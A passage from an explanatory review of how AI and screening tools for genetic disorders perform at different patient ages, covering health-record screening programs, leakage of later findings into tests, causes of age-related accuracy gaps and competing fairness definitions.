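Both models diagnose 90% of the realistic children and 50% of the realistic adults, a gap of 40 points. Changing the age first and then the findings divides this gap into two parts:

- Model A: (90 − 60) + (60 − 50) = 30 + 10
- Model B: (90 − 88) + (88 − 50) = 2 + 38

Model A is almost as accurate with the adult findings as with the child's, but its accuracy falls 30 points when the stated age changes to 40. Model B's accuracy hardly changes with the stated age, but the model does poorly on the adult findings. It may not have learned these findings, or they may not be distinctive enough for anyone to make the diagnosis. Giving the same cases to specialists would help distinguish these possibilities.

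*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses a similar method for other patient characteristics. The researchers added a single phrase to a case, such as a statement that the patient had no insurance, and left the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged. They also ran each case without an added phrase. An age test could include a version with no stated age, which would show whether stating a child's age raises the model's accuracy or stating an adult's age lowers it.

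A model can be right to change its diagnosis when the patient's stated age changes. If a disorder is almost unknown in adults, a good model should give it a lower probability when the patient is 40. The five categories from Othman and colleagues help identify when age should matter. Age should matter a great deal for a disorder limited to childhood, but it should make little difference for Treacher Collins syndrome, which affects the bones of the face from birth and looks much the same throughout life.

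The test needs both disorders for which the patient's age should not affect the diagnosis and disorders for which it should, because a model that ignored age would do perfectly on the first kind. *MedEinst* (2026) uses pairs of cases that differ in one fact that ought to change the diagnosis. In one pair, the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein, while the long description of symptoms stays the same. A model that gives the same diagnosis for both cases has failed to account for the changed history.

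Changing a patient's age while keeping the findings fixed is difficult because the same finding can mean different things at different ages. A heart rate of 140, for example, is normal in a newborn but not in a resting adult. Phrases such as "not yet walking" or "misses school" also indicate a child, even if the first line gives the age as 40. The cases would need findings that are plausible at both ages, which is easiest for disorders that change little with age.

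Comparing accuracy across ages also requires descriptions in the same style, because parents and doctors usually describe a young child's symptoms, while adults can describe their own. NIH's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* (2024) reports that the best of ten models identified 90% of conditions from textbook-style questions, but only 21% from patients' own accounts. The patients had rarer conditions, but the models did better when researchers rewrote questions about those conditions in the textbook style.

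Patients' accounts may also leave out the age. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a language model retold 1,000 exam cases in different voices. The clinical version gave the age as a number in 99.9% of cases, while two versions that sounded more like ordinary patients did so in about half. In a study that compared doctors' notes about children with adults' own accounts, a difference in accuracy caused by the writing could look like an effect of age.

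## Screening health records for undiagnosed genetic disorders at different ages

Doctors use facial analysis, heart tests and language models on patients they have already decided to examine. A screening program instead searches a whole health system's electronic records for people who may have a genetic disorder that nobody has looked for. It can use only what doctors have recorded so far, which may be a single hospital stay for a one-year-old but hundreds of entries for a 15-year-old.

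### How a program searches a record

Searching records for a disorder's diagnosis code finds only people who already have the diagnosis, and most rare disorders have no code. *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders* (Webb, Lau and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 6,519 rare disorders, of which 11% had a code in the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases and 21% had one in the tenth. Programs therefore look for combinations of symptoms, tests and treatments that suggest a disorder.

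One method is the phenotype risk score, which *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* describes. Researchers take the known features of a disorder, match each one to codes in the record, and give every patient

score = Σ log(1/pᵢ),

where the sum covers the features that the patient has, and pᵢ is the share of people with feature i. A rare feature therefore adds more than a common one. Other programs apply rules written by experts, or use a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions about their records, and the forest combines the trees' answers. To use written notes, a program first has to convert them into standard terms.

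The signs of a disorder can take decades to build up in a record. Movaghar, Page and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing artificial intelligence-assisted pre-screening for fragile X syndrome*, followed 52 people with fragile X syndrome, the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability. Codes for developmental delay and speech problems appeared at a median age of 5, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder at 7.5, anxiety at 10 and intellectual disability at 16. The diagnosis of fragile X came at 31.5. A program would typically find none of these codes at age 1, and would still not find the one for intellectual disability at 15. (The group left out people diagnosed before the age of 10, so these ages are later than they would be for all patients.)

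Records also have gaps, because patients move or change doctors. *A longitudinal footprint of genetic epilepsies using automated electronic medical record interpretation* (Ganesan, Galer and colleagues, 2020) covered 658 people with known or presumed genetic epilepsy at a children's hospital. It divided the years from birth to 25 into three-month intervals, and no interval had data on more than 266 people. The amount of care patients receive also changes with age. *Healthcare utilization and clinical characteristics of genetic epilepsy in electronic health records* (Boßelmann, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with likely genetic and other epilepsies at the Cleveland Clinic. The relative difference in healthcare encounters was largest at ages 18 to 20, when patients move to adult care. At those ages, patients with a likely genetic cause had 6.2 encounters a year, compared with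 3.6 for the others.

### PheIndex, from birth to age 3

PheIndex, the program that Webb and colleagues built, looks for children whose illness suggests a genetic disorder, but it doesn't identify which disorder. A clinical geneticist chose its 13 criteria. The five major criteria are a stay of at least four days in newborn intensive care for a full-term baby, long or repeated hospital stays later, heart surgery, a code for metabolic disease, and death in hospital. The eight minor criteria are tube feeding, breathing support, developmental delay, a CT or MRI scan, a genetic test, a metabolic test, many emergency visits, and visits to several kinds of specialist. PheIndex flags any child who has died, or who meets two major criteria, one major and one minor, or five minor.

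These rules favour disorders that make newborns seriously ill. A full-term baby who spends four days in intensive care and has an MRI meets the conditions within a week of birth. A two-year-old with developmental delay who has seen three kinds of specialist and had an MRI and a genetic test meets only four minor criteria, so PheIndex does not flag the child.

Among 93,154 live births at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, PheIndex flagged 1,088 children (1.2%). Doctors reviewed the charts of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged children, and excluded 12 flagged charts with too little information. They judged that 85 of the remaining 88 flagged children and nine of the 100 unflagged children definitely or possibly had a genetic disorder. This gives a sensitivity of 90% (85 of 94) and a specificity of 97% (91 of 94).

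The 90% sensitivity cannot hold for all the births. Webb and colleagues assume that at least 3% of newborns have a rare genetic disorder, which would be about 2,795 of these children. Even if all 1,088 flags were correct, PheIndex would have found at most 39% of the affected children. The review produced a much higher sensitivity because half its charts came from the 1.2% of children whom PheIndex had flagged, so affected children without a flag were heavily underrepresented. Webb and colleagues also estimate a PPV of about 48% in the general population, but they calculated it from the same sensitivity and specificity.

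Some children were not flagged because they had almost no record. The median age at the last recorded contact was 16 days, and only a quarter had any contact after about 20 months. Many criteria, such as developmental delay or five emergency visits, take longer than that to meet.

Webb and colleagues show when children first met each criterion, but they report accuracy only for the whole range from birth to age 3. PheIndex may perform quite differently at one month than at three years, and the reported accuracy would not show it.

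### A model for primary ciliary dyskinesia in under-18s

In primary ciliary dyskinesia, the tiny hairs that clear mucus from the airways do not move properly. Patients get repeated ear, sinus and lung infections, and nearly half have their internal organs arranged in mirror image. The disorder affects at least 1 in 7,554 people and has no specific diagnosis code.

In *Feasibility of machine learning analysis for the identification of patients*, Burns, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on US insurance claims from 82 children with a confirmed diagnosis and 4,161 controls of similar age, sex and location. They divided the data into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. Sensitivity ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and positive predictive value (PPV) from 0.45 to 0.73. Each part contained only about 16 diagnosed children, so the gap between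 the lowest and highest sensitivity amounts to about three children.

The positive predictive value (PPV) would be lower in practice. The data had one patient for every 51 controls, but Burns and colleagues expected one in 159 among the 1.38 million children they wanted to screen, all of whom had claims for related problems. At that prevalence, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 0.21 to 0.46.

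The group then added to the training data 319 children whose claims suggested the disorder but who had no confirmed diagnosis. The retrained model flagged 7,705 of the 1.38 million children, close to the 8,667 cases the group expected. The model could still have flagged the wrong children, and the group could not test them because the claims were anonymous.

Burns and colleagues give no results by age either, and their method removes much of the information about age. For each feature, such as the number of pneumonias, they calculated a score for every year and kept only the highest. A 15-year-old has more years that could produce a high score than a two-year-old does. To protect privacy, they also deleted all codes from the newborn period. Breathing trouble at birth is one of the earliest signs of the disorder, so deleting these codes probably hurts detection most in infants.

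### How later findings leak into a test

The main error in testing these programs is using each patient's whole record. A program that screens a child at age 5 has only five years of entries. If researchers test it on records that continue to age 15, the test includes signs from the next ten years, which makes the program look more accurate than it would be at age 5.

Entries that result from the diagnosis itself cause the most trouble. In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write that, for many patients, doctors record symptoms and tests only after confirming the disease. The model for primary ciliary dyskinesia is open to this problem because it takes the highest score from all available years, and Burns and colleagues do not describe excluding entries made after diagnosis. Its features also include nasal biopsies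 and genetic tests. The group included these to find patients whose first tests had been inconclusive, but a child not suspected of having the disorder is unlikely to have had them. PheIndex has a milder form of the same problem because it counts a genetic test towards a flag.

*The Use of Deep Learning and Machine Learning* reviewed 20 studies that used health records to detect various diseases. Nine gave their models all the available data, while ten cut the record off at an earlier point and tried to predict what came later.

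A hypothetical girl with primary ciliary dyskinesia shows the difference. The program calculates the phenotype risk score with base-10 logarithms, so a feature found in 1 in 100 children adds 2 points. It flags anyone who scores at least 8.

| Age when recorded | Entry | Share of children with it | Points | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Breathing trouble | 1 in 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Repeated ear infections | 1 in 10 | 1 | 3 |
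| 4 | Persistent wet cough | 1 in 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | Chronic sinusitis | 1 in 100 | 2 | 7 |
| 11 | Bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 13 | Specialised breath test, followed by the diagnosis | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 14 |
| 14 | Inhaled salt solution to loosen mucus | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 17 |

If researchers use only the records up to each age, the patient has 2 points at age 1, 5 at age 5 and 10 at age 12. The program misses her at ages 1 and 5 and flags her at 12, a year before her doctors diagnose her. If researchers use her whole record, she has 17 points and counts as a success, even in a test of a program meant for infants.

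If a scan found the bronchiectasis at 13 instead of 11, she would have only 7 points at age 12, and the program would not flag her until her doctors were already investigating. With the whole record, she would still score 17.

A lower threshold for infants would not help much. With a threshold of 2, the program would flag her at age 1, but it would also flag all the other babies who had breathing trouble at birth. That is 1,000 of every 100,000 babies, and at most about 13 of them would have the disorder.

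Researchers also have to cut off the controls' records at the same age. An unaffected 12-year-old has had many years to accumulate records of ear infections and coughs, so comparing affected children at age 5 with controls at age 12 would make the program look less accurate than it is. Researchers need to handle children who left the health system before the cutoff age separately, since a missing record does not mean that a child had no symptoms.

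### Cutting the record before the diagnosis

Movaghar and colleagues avoided the worst leakage by using only what was in each record five years before the diagnosis of fragile X. They trained a random forest at one Wisconsin health system and tested it on 52 patients and 5,200 controls at another, where it had an AUC of 0.717. A model trained and tested within the second system had an AUC of 0.795.

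However, the AUC for five years before diagnosis combines patients of very different ages, since someone diagnosed at 10 was 5 at that point and someone diagnosed at 84 was 79. The researchers also excluded 35 of the 87 patients because they had been diagnosed before the age of 10 and their earlier records were too short. The result therefore does not apply to toddlers, for whom an early diagnosis might matter most.

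Boardman-Pretty and colleagues instead worked out when a program would first have flagged each patient. They tested MendelScan, the UK company Mendelian's set of 42 algorithms for 34 rare diseases, on family doctors' records of 39,655 patients and two million controls. The algorithms flag very few people, with a median specificity of 99.997% and a median sensitivity of 3.8%.

For Turner syndrome, in which a girl lacks all or part of one X chromosome, most of the flags came after the diagnosis. Most came before it for common variable immunodeficiency, an immune disorder that is sometimes inherited. That algorithm flagged 9.7% of patients, about 82% of them before diagnosis. Its sensitivity for undiagnosed patients was therefore about 8%, or about 4% counting only flags at least a year before diagnosis.

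The study does not break these results down by age, but one algorithm had low sensitivity because children's records often lack some of the data it uses. It looks for hypophosphatasia, a bone disease, in people under 16, and relies partly on blood tests that family doctors seldom order for children.

### When the same sign means different things at different ages

A program could use both each sign and the age at which it appeared. Ganesan and colleagues tested whether records are accurate enough for this. For each gene and each three-month interval, they compared how often a sign appeared in people with a variant in that gene and in everyone else with epilepsy. Four links remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Two linked *STXBP1* to infantile spasms and epileptic spasms, which are types of seizure, at six months. The others linked *SCN1A* to prolonged seizures at age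 1 and *PURA* to severe intellectual disability at nine years and nine months. All four match what doctors already knew about these conditions, which suggests that the recorded ages are usable.

*Clinical signatures of genetic epilepsies precede diagnosis in electronic medical records* (2024) extended this work to the notes of 32,112 people with childhood epilepsy. Children with developmental differences recorded between six and nine months of age were about five times as likely to receive a genetic diagnosis later. Signs linked to a genetic cause appeared a median of 3.6 years before the DNA result. Random forests predicted *SCN1A* disorders with an AUC of 0.91 and any genetic diagnosis with an AUC of 0.82. A single AUC does not show the age at which a prediction becomes reliable. Measuring that would require testing the models on the same children's records, cut off at successive ages.

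One related tool does have results by age, but it uses questionnaires and interviews with parents or carers, not health records. Donnelly, Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the neurodevelopmental and psychiatric signatures of genomic disorders*, trained the tool to distinguish young people with genetic conditions that affect development from their unaffected siblings. Its AUC was 0.915 in a test set of 100 people and did not differ consistently between five age groups. But the test set included only 28 siblings, or about six per age group, so the study could have missed even a large difference.

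## Why accuracy differs between ages

Few diagnostic tools for genetic disorders have results published by age, and those results show no consistent trend with age. The table compares the five cases, with two rows each for the general facial tools and the heart tests.

| Case | Test group | Ages that did worse | Size of the gap | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-syndrome face classifier | Ten affected people per age and syndrome | 35 and over, for 22q11.2 deletion only | Found 50% of affected people, against 75% at younger ages | Weak (p = 0.14) |
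| D-Score | Several thousand photographs | Older people, who got higher scores, especially controls | No error rates by age | Direction reported, size unknown |
| GestaltMatcher | 470 photographs with a known age | 10 and over | Right syndrome missing from the first 30 in 14.5%, against 9.5% | Weak (p ≈ 0.1) |
| Heart tests, children | 300 patients aged 18 or under | Under 5 | AUC 0.93, against 0.99 at 15 to 18 | Weak, probably few patients under 5 |
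| Heart tests, adults | 773 patients and 3,867 controls | 60 and over | False alarms in 13% of controls at 60 to 79 and 19% from 80, against 6% under 40 | Strong for false alarms, weak for missed cases |
| Language models | Invented patients with up to 282 conditions | None clearly | 34% of management plans fully right for children, 26% for adults | Weak, could favour either group |
| Health records | 93,154 births (PheIndex); 82 patients under 18 (primary ciliary dyskinesia) | Unknown | Not reported | No evidence either way |

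Accuracy was lower for older people in several rows of the table and for children under 5 in one, while Duong and colleagues found little difference between ages for Williams syndrome. Gaps in the training data don't easily explain the results for the Mayo Clinic's ECG network. It was trained on adults with an average age of about 55, yet it did at least as well in children overall. It also raised more false alarms at ages 60 to 79 than under 40, although its training data probably covered the older group well.

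Six explanations could account for such gaps: too few training examples at an age, signs that are weak or absent at that age, changes in how healthy people look as they age, a different mix of diseases, missed or late diagnoses, and poorer images or signals. Accuracy figures alone can't show which explanations apply. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, a 2025 guide to fairness in image analysis, notes that researchers can always construct opposing causal accounts that fit the same dataset equally well. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers need a further observation for which they predict different results.

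### Too few examples, or a harder task

Training reduces a tool's average error over all its examples. If 95% of the examples are children, errors on adults have little effect on that average, and the tool has few adults to learn from. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes two separate reasons a model may do worse in one group. The model may fall short of the accuracy theoretically possible for that group, for instance because the training data contain too few such patients. The task may also be harder in that group, in which case the model can do worse even with plenty of examples.

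As an invented illustration, suppose that a tool's error rate after training on n images from an age group is

E(n) = b + 1/√n,

where b is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

| Group | b | Images now | Error now | Error with four times as many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 5% | 400 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Adults, if examples are scarce | 5% | 25 | 25% | 15% |
| Adults, if the task is harder | 20% | 400 | 25% | 22.5% |

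Both adult groups now have an error rate of 25%. With 400 images, the first group's error rate would fall to 10%, the current rate for children, but the second group's can never fall below 20%. A developer who has no new images can test whether more would help by retraining without half of the adult images. If accuracy in adults hardly changes, more images of the same kind will probably not help much.

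Sadafi, Hehr and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Age and Sex Bias in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested a network on age groups left out of its training data. They studied acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The genetic changes that define its subtypes arise in blood cells during life and are not inherited, so the study is relevant here only for its method. They used microscope images of blood cells from 129 patients, each with one of four subtypes, and from 60 healthy donors. They divided these people into five age groups and, for each group in turn, trained the network on the other four and tested it on that group.

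The network did poorly on patients aged about 73 to 86 with a subtype called *RUNX1::RUNX1T1*, and on two other subtypes in adults aged about 20 to 33. Sadafi and colleagues attribute this to the absence of those ages from the training data, but they never tested the same patients after training with their age group included. The network might still have done just as badly on the oldest patients, because the group also notes that blood samples from older people are of poorer quality.

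Sadafi and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like PPV, depends on how common each subtype is. If *RUNX1::RUNX1T1* was rarer among the oldest patients, the score for that group would be lower even if the network recognised the subtype equally well at every age.

Each subtype also had only six or seven patients at each age, on average. The significance tests compared five training runs with different random starting points, so they mostly measure how much the results vary between runs, not whether other patients of the same age would give the same result. A clearer experiment would train the network twice on equal numbers of patients, once with older patients and once without, and test both on a separate set of older patients.

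Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compared accuracy at each age with that age's share of the data. They trained a neural network on each of three public collections of chest X-rays to recognise normal X-rays and five findings, such as pneumonia. These findings are not specific to genetic disorders, but the collections are far larger than any set of photographs of people with genetic syndromes.

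| Collection | Under 40: share, AUC | 40 to 64: share, AUC | 65 and over: share, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 19%, 0.60 | 49%, 0.88 | 32%, 0.75 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 32%, 0.85 | 56%, 0.94 | 12%, 0.61 |
| PadChest | 6%, 0.68 | 31%, 0.97 | 63%, 0.82 |

In CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, the groups with more images had higher AUCs. But in PadChest, the oldest group had a lower AUC than the middle group despite having twice as many images, so a shortage of examples cannot explain that difference. In ChestX-ray14, the oldest group had the lowest AUC, although Rafferty and Rajan write that performance was worst for patients under 40 in all three collections.

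Some of these averages are also unreliable. PadChest had only 48 images of a collapsed lung, so its test set, a tenth of the collection, contained about five. These were spread over three age groups, yet the condition makes up a sixth of each average.

Another way to separate the effect of scarce training data from the difficulty of the cases is to compare the software with doctors, who did not learn from the same dataset. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, tested their own model and three radiologists on chest X-rays. Accuracy declined in the two oldest of four age groups. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 5.7 percentage points for the model and 11.8 to 14.4 points for the radiologists working without it.

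The older patients' X-rays were probably harder to read, because a shortage of older patients in the model's training data cannot explain the radiologists' mistakes. The evidence is not conclusive, since less reliable labels for older patients would have lowered the scores of both the model and the radiologists. Geneticists did no better than the classifier at recognising 22q11.2 deletion in older adults, which also suggests that the task is harder at older ages.

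### Signs that have not appeared yet

A carrier who has no signs yet gives a tool that relies on them nothing to detect. Suppose that a tool flags a share s of the carriers who have signs and a share f of people who have none. If the reference standard is a DNA test, the tool's sensitivity at age t is

s × F(t) + f × (1 − F(t)),

where F(t) is the age-dependent penetrance, the share of carriers with signs by that age. Take s = 90% and f = 5%, and use the penetrance estimates for facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy in carriers of six to eight copies of the DNA segment: 35% at age 20, 60% at 40 and 81% at 60. The tool's sensitivity is then 35% at 20, 56% at 40 and 74% at 60. If the standard were a neurologist's examination for muscle weakness, it would be 90% at every age.

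Researchers can investigate the cause of an accuracy gap between ages by comparing patients whose signs are equally strong, such as those with equally thick heart walls. The gap should disappear if weak or absent signs caused it, but remain if the tool lacked training examples from one age. Researchers can also retest the same people later, because a negative result caused by weak or absent signs should turn positive as the signs develop.

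### Healthy people who look different

A tool can mistake normal features of one age for disease. This mainly causes false alarms, so specificity falls while sensitivity stays the same or rises. Weak signs of a disorder instead lower sensitivity without changing specificity.

The rise in D-Score with age, which was strongest in controls, fits this explanation. The two causes that Reiter and colleagues suspect, signs of ageing and too few adults in the training data, may be the same problem, since a tool trained on enough healthy 60-year-olds might score their faces as normal. Retraining D-Score with more healthy adults would test whether the false alarms came only from a lack of examples. If they persisted, some healthy older faces may be too similar to affected ones to tell apart in a photograph.

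In the heart tests, it is harder to tell whether false alarms rise with age because of normal ageing or because of other diseases that thicken the heart. Researchers could repeat the comparison using only controls with normal heart scans. If false alarms still rose with age, these diseases could not be the whole explanation.

Sometimes the tool only needs a different threshold. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) expect this when groups differ in their make-up or in how common a disease is, but the relationship between the image and the disease is the same in each group.

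### A different mix of diseases

A tool's average accuracy can differ between ages because the mix of disorders differs, even if age has no effect on how well the tool recognises any one of them. Suppose it diagnoses 90% of patients with a distinctive disorder and 40% of patients with a subtle one, whatever their age. If 80% of the affected children and 20% of the affected adults have the distinctive disorder, the tool diagnoses 80% of the children and 50% of the adults. Giving the two disorders equal weight at each age makes both figures 65%. A gap caused only by the mix of disorders disappears after this reweighting, and any gap that remains needs another explanation.

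*Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* (Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2025) found differences between age groups in a test of health advice rather than genetic diagnosis. The researchers asked seven models whether 25 invented people should try measures such as fasting or exercise to stay healthy for longer. All seven did best with people over 60. The strongest model, GPT-4o, scored 0.78 for this group, 0.63 for people aged 40 to 60 and 0.67 for those aged 20 to 39.

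The age groups had different diseases. Some of the younger people had signs of hormonal disorders such as Cushing syndrome, while some of the older ones had osteoporosis or heart disease. The models performed better on the common diseases of old age than on the rarer hormonal ones. Jarchow and colleagues conclude that this difference in diseases may explain at least part of the apparent age bias.

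It is unclear how much of the difference in accuracy comes from disease rather than age. Each of these diseases occurred only at particular ages, so reweighting cannot separate the two effects. Changing only the stated age in each case would have tested the effect of age more directly, but the researchers did not try this. Although the study collected 56,000 answers, only seven of the invented patients were over 60, so the results may depend heavily on those seven cases.

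The same disease can also be more severe in one group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose doctors consistently diagnose a disease later, when it looks worse on an X-ray. If this happened to adults, a tool might recognise the disease more easily in them than in children, but only because the test didn't include early adult cases.

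### Diagnoses that doctors miss

When doctors miss a disorder, researchers may count affected people as controls. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on bias in medical imaging, uses the term "annotation disparity" for diagnosing or labelling different groups by different criteria. Such differences in labelling can create a gap in accuracy between ages or hide one.

A tool could look as accurate in adults as in children when it is much worse, because researchers may count adults with an undiagnosed disorder as healthy. Suppose 40 adults in a study have a disorder, but doctors have diagnosed only the 20 with obvious signs. A tool flags 18 of those 20 and six of the 20 undiagnosed adults. Researchers would report a sensitivity of 90% (18 of 20), although the tool found only 60% of the affected adults (24 of 40). They would also count the six as false alarms.

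To check for this, researchers can give the same reference test, such as DNA sequencing or a heart scan, to a random sample of people at each age, including people the tool did not flag. Following patients for longer can also help. Viz.ai's ECG algorithm for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy flagged 27 patients more than a year before their doctors diagnosed them, in one case 16.3 years before. A study that ended before those diagnoses would have counted these results as false alarms.

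Wrong labels may also affect the chest X-ray comparison. Software extracted CheXpert's labels from written reports. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 of its images, and each agreed with only about half of the labels. The check did not compare ages, so label errors could account for some of the gap between CheXpert's age groups. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a model is unlikely to perform well across all groups if its training labels are less accurate for some of them.

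### Poorer images and signals

Accuracy can differ between ages because the quality of the data can differ, and poor quality can hide signs of a disorder. Small children may move during an ECG, and the only published photograph of an older patient may be blurry and black-and-white. Researchers can test the effect of image quality by degrading the better images, for example by blurring the children's photographs until they are as unclear as the adults'. If the tool's accuracy in children then falls to the adult level, image quality alone could explain the gap. Researchers could also take clearer photographs of the same adults and see whether accuracy improves.

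Poor test images are unlikely to be the main reason the classifier missed older adults with 22q11.2 deletion, because Duong and colleagues chose only colour photographs for testing and checked that each was clear enough for a person to judge. Poor training images could have contributed. They included some black-and-white photographs in their dataset and warn that the types of images may have differed between groups.

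### Choosing a remedy

In a summary of *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen and colleagues argue that equal performance is achievable in most medical applications, though it may take a long time. The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If examples are scarce, adding data from more patients of the affected age helps. If the errors are false alarms in healthy people, the developer needs data from more healthy people of that age, who are much easier to find than patients with a rare disorder. If the AUC is the same at both ages, changing the threshold may be enough.

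When the labels are wrong, adding data can fail to help or even do harm, because the tool learns the same mistakes from more examples. Mislabeled patients need a better reference test, and poor images need to be replaced with clearer ones. If the accuracy gap between ages comes only from the mix of diseases, the tool may already be equally accurate for children and adults with the same disorder. Retraining it to make the averages equal would not address its poor accuracy on the harder disorders.

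More training data cannot help a model detect a sign that has not yet appeared. In the muscular dystrophy example, 65% of carriers have no weakness at age 20. About 38% of those carriers (25 of 65) will have developed it by 40, so a repeat examination can identify patients who had no weakness at the first. A DNA test could identify the carriers at 20, although it would not show whether or when each of them would become weak. Similarly, a child from a family with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy may need repeat heart tests after a normal ECG at age six, or a DNA test if the family's variant is known.

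More photographs of older adults with 22q11.2 deletion might improve the classifier but still leave it less accurate than it is for Williams syndrome, so a DNA test may also be needed. The test can detect the deletion at any age, however subtle the person's facial features are.

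## When an accuracy gap between ages is unfair

A difference in a tool's accuracy between ages is unjust only if it harms patients, and only if someone could reasonably have prevented that harm and had no good reason to accept it. Researchers need enough patients at each age to show that accuracy differs, and they need to know what happens to patients after a right or wrong result to show harm.

The Mayo Clinic's ECG network raised about twice as many false alarms at ages 60 to 79 as under 40, so some older people would have heart scans they did not need. But if those false alarms come from other diseases that thicken the heart, and nobody can yet tell these diseases from the genetic disorder on an ECG, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged the patients.

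The cause of an accuracy gap therefore affects whether it is unfair. If a 20-year-old carrier of muscular dystrophy has no weakness, it is not unfair for a tool to find none. Adults have a stronger complaint if a tool misses their disorders because insurers paid mainly for children's DNA tests, which left few adult cases to train it on. Insurers and developers made the choices that led to this gap and could change them.

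### How age differs from race and sex

Doctors legitimately use age in almost every diagnosis, and a tool that gave a newborn and a pensioner the same list of likely disorders would be a bad one. In this respect, age differs more clearly from race than from sex, which also matters in many diagnoses.

People also grow older, so a tool that works badly for adults may have worked well for them as children, whereas one that works badly for women usually does so for the same people all their lives. If everyone passes through both the ages at which a tool works well and those at which it works badly, nobody is worse off than anyone else over a lifetime.

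This argument is weak for rare disorders, because a patient may need the diagnosis at a particular age. Infants with untreated infantile-onset Pompe disease commonly die within two years, so a tool that could recognise their disease only at 30 would not help them.

The argument that good and bad years even out over a lifetime also assumes that the same tool is available throughout. Someone who is 50 in 2026 was a child in the 1980s, decades before these tools existed, and can use them only at the ages when they are less accurate. Today's children will probably have different tools by the time they are 50. So for most people now alive, the good and bad years will not even out.

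### What a mistake costs at different ages

An infant with primary carnitine deficiency might stop eating during a cold. The child's blood sugar then falls, which can cause brain damage or death if untreated. A doctor can correct the low blood sugar without knowing the cause, but a child without a diagnosis goes home without the carnitine that would help prevent the next episode. A diagnosis two years later may come too late to prevent brain damage or death.

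The second is a 45-year-old with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome whose doctors have never suspected it. Nobody monitors her heart or her calcium, although the syndrome can make the glands that control calcium fail, and low calcium can cause seizures. Each year without a diagnosis adds a little risk, but a diagnosis at 46 would still be useful. It would also tell her that each of her children had a 50% chance of inheriting the deletion.

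The group with the lower accuracy may not suffer the greater harm. Suppose that a tool misses 10% of 1,000 affected infants and 50% of 1,000 affected adults, and that a missed infant loses 20 healthy years on average and a missed adult loses two. The infants would lose 2,000 healthy years in total and the adults 1,000. A developer who looked only at sensitivity would work on the adults first. That could still be the right choice if adult misses were much cheaper to prevent, but the developer would need more than the sensitivities to know.

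False alarms cause harm too, and that harm also varies with age. The parents of a healthy baby may spend weeks fearing a serious disorder while they wait for DNA results. A teenager flagged for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy may have to stop competitive sport until a heart scan rules it out. An adult in the United States may have to pay for the follow-up test. DNA tests can also find variants whose effects are unknown, which leaves a healthy person with a worry that doctors can't resolve.

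### Four definitions of equal treatment

Researchers use several definitions of a fair tool. Applied to age, four common ones are:

| Criterion | What it requires at every age |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | The tool flags the same share of affected people |
| Equal false positive rate | The tool flags the same share of unaffected people |
| Equal PPV | The same share of flagged people have the disorder |
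| Calibration within groups | Of the people given a probability s, a share s have the disorder |

*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes equal rates of missed disease as a form of "equal opportunity", meaning that a sick person has the same chance of detection in every group.

All four sound reasonable, but a tool that makes mistakes cannot meet them all when a disorder is more common at one age than another. Suppose that a disorder affects 2% of the children whom a clinic tests and 0.2% of the adults, and that the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both groups. Among 100,000 people in each group, it would do the following:

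| | Affected | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children (2%) | 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Adults (0.2%) | 200 | 180 | 4,990 | 3.5% |

The tool meets the first two criteria exactly, yet a flagged child is almost eight times as likely as a flagged adult to have the disorder. Rearranging the formula for PPV shows why this has to happen. With prevalence p,

false positive rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

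If sensitivity and PPV are the same at both ages, the false positive rate has to change in proportion to p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. That quantity is about ten times smaller for the adults, so their false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%. All three measures can be the same at both ages only if prevalence is equal or the tool raises no false alarms.

The same pattern appears in real data. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, tested a network on 217,672 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Most breast cancer is not due to a single inherited variant, so the study is useful here mainly for its method. Across six age groups, the correlation between PPV and prevalence was 0.97. In patients under 40, 28% of the images were suspicious or worse, probably because the collection included many younger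 patients at high risk. At ages 70 to 79, only 2.3% were, and the PPV was significantly lower.

Calibration conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. If a tool is calibrated, its average stated probability in a group equals the prevalence p. Let m₁ be the average probability it gives to affected people and m₀ the average it gives to unaffected people. Then

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, so p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁).

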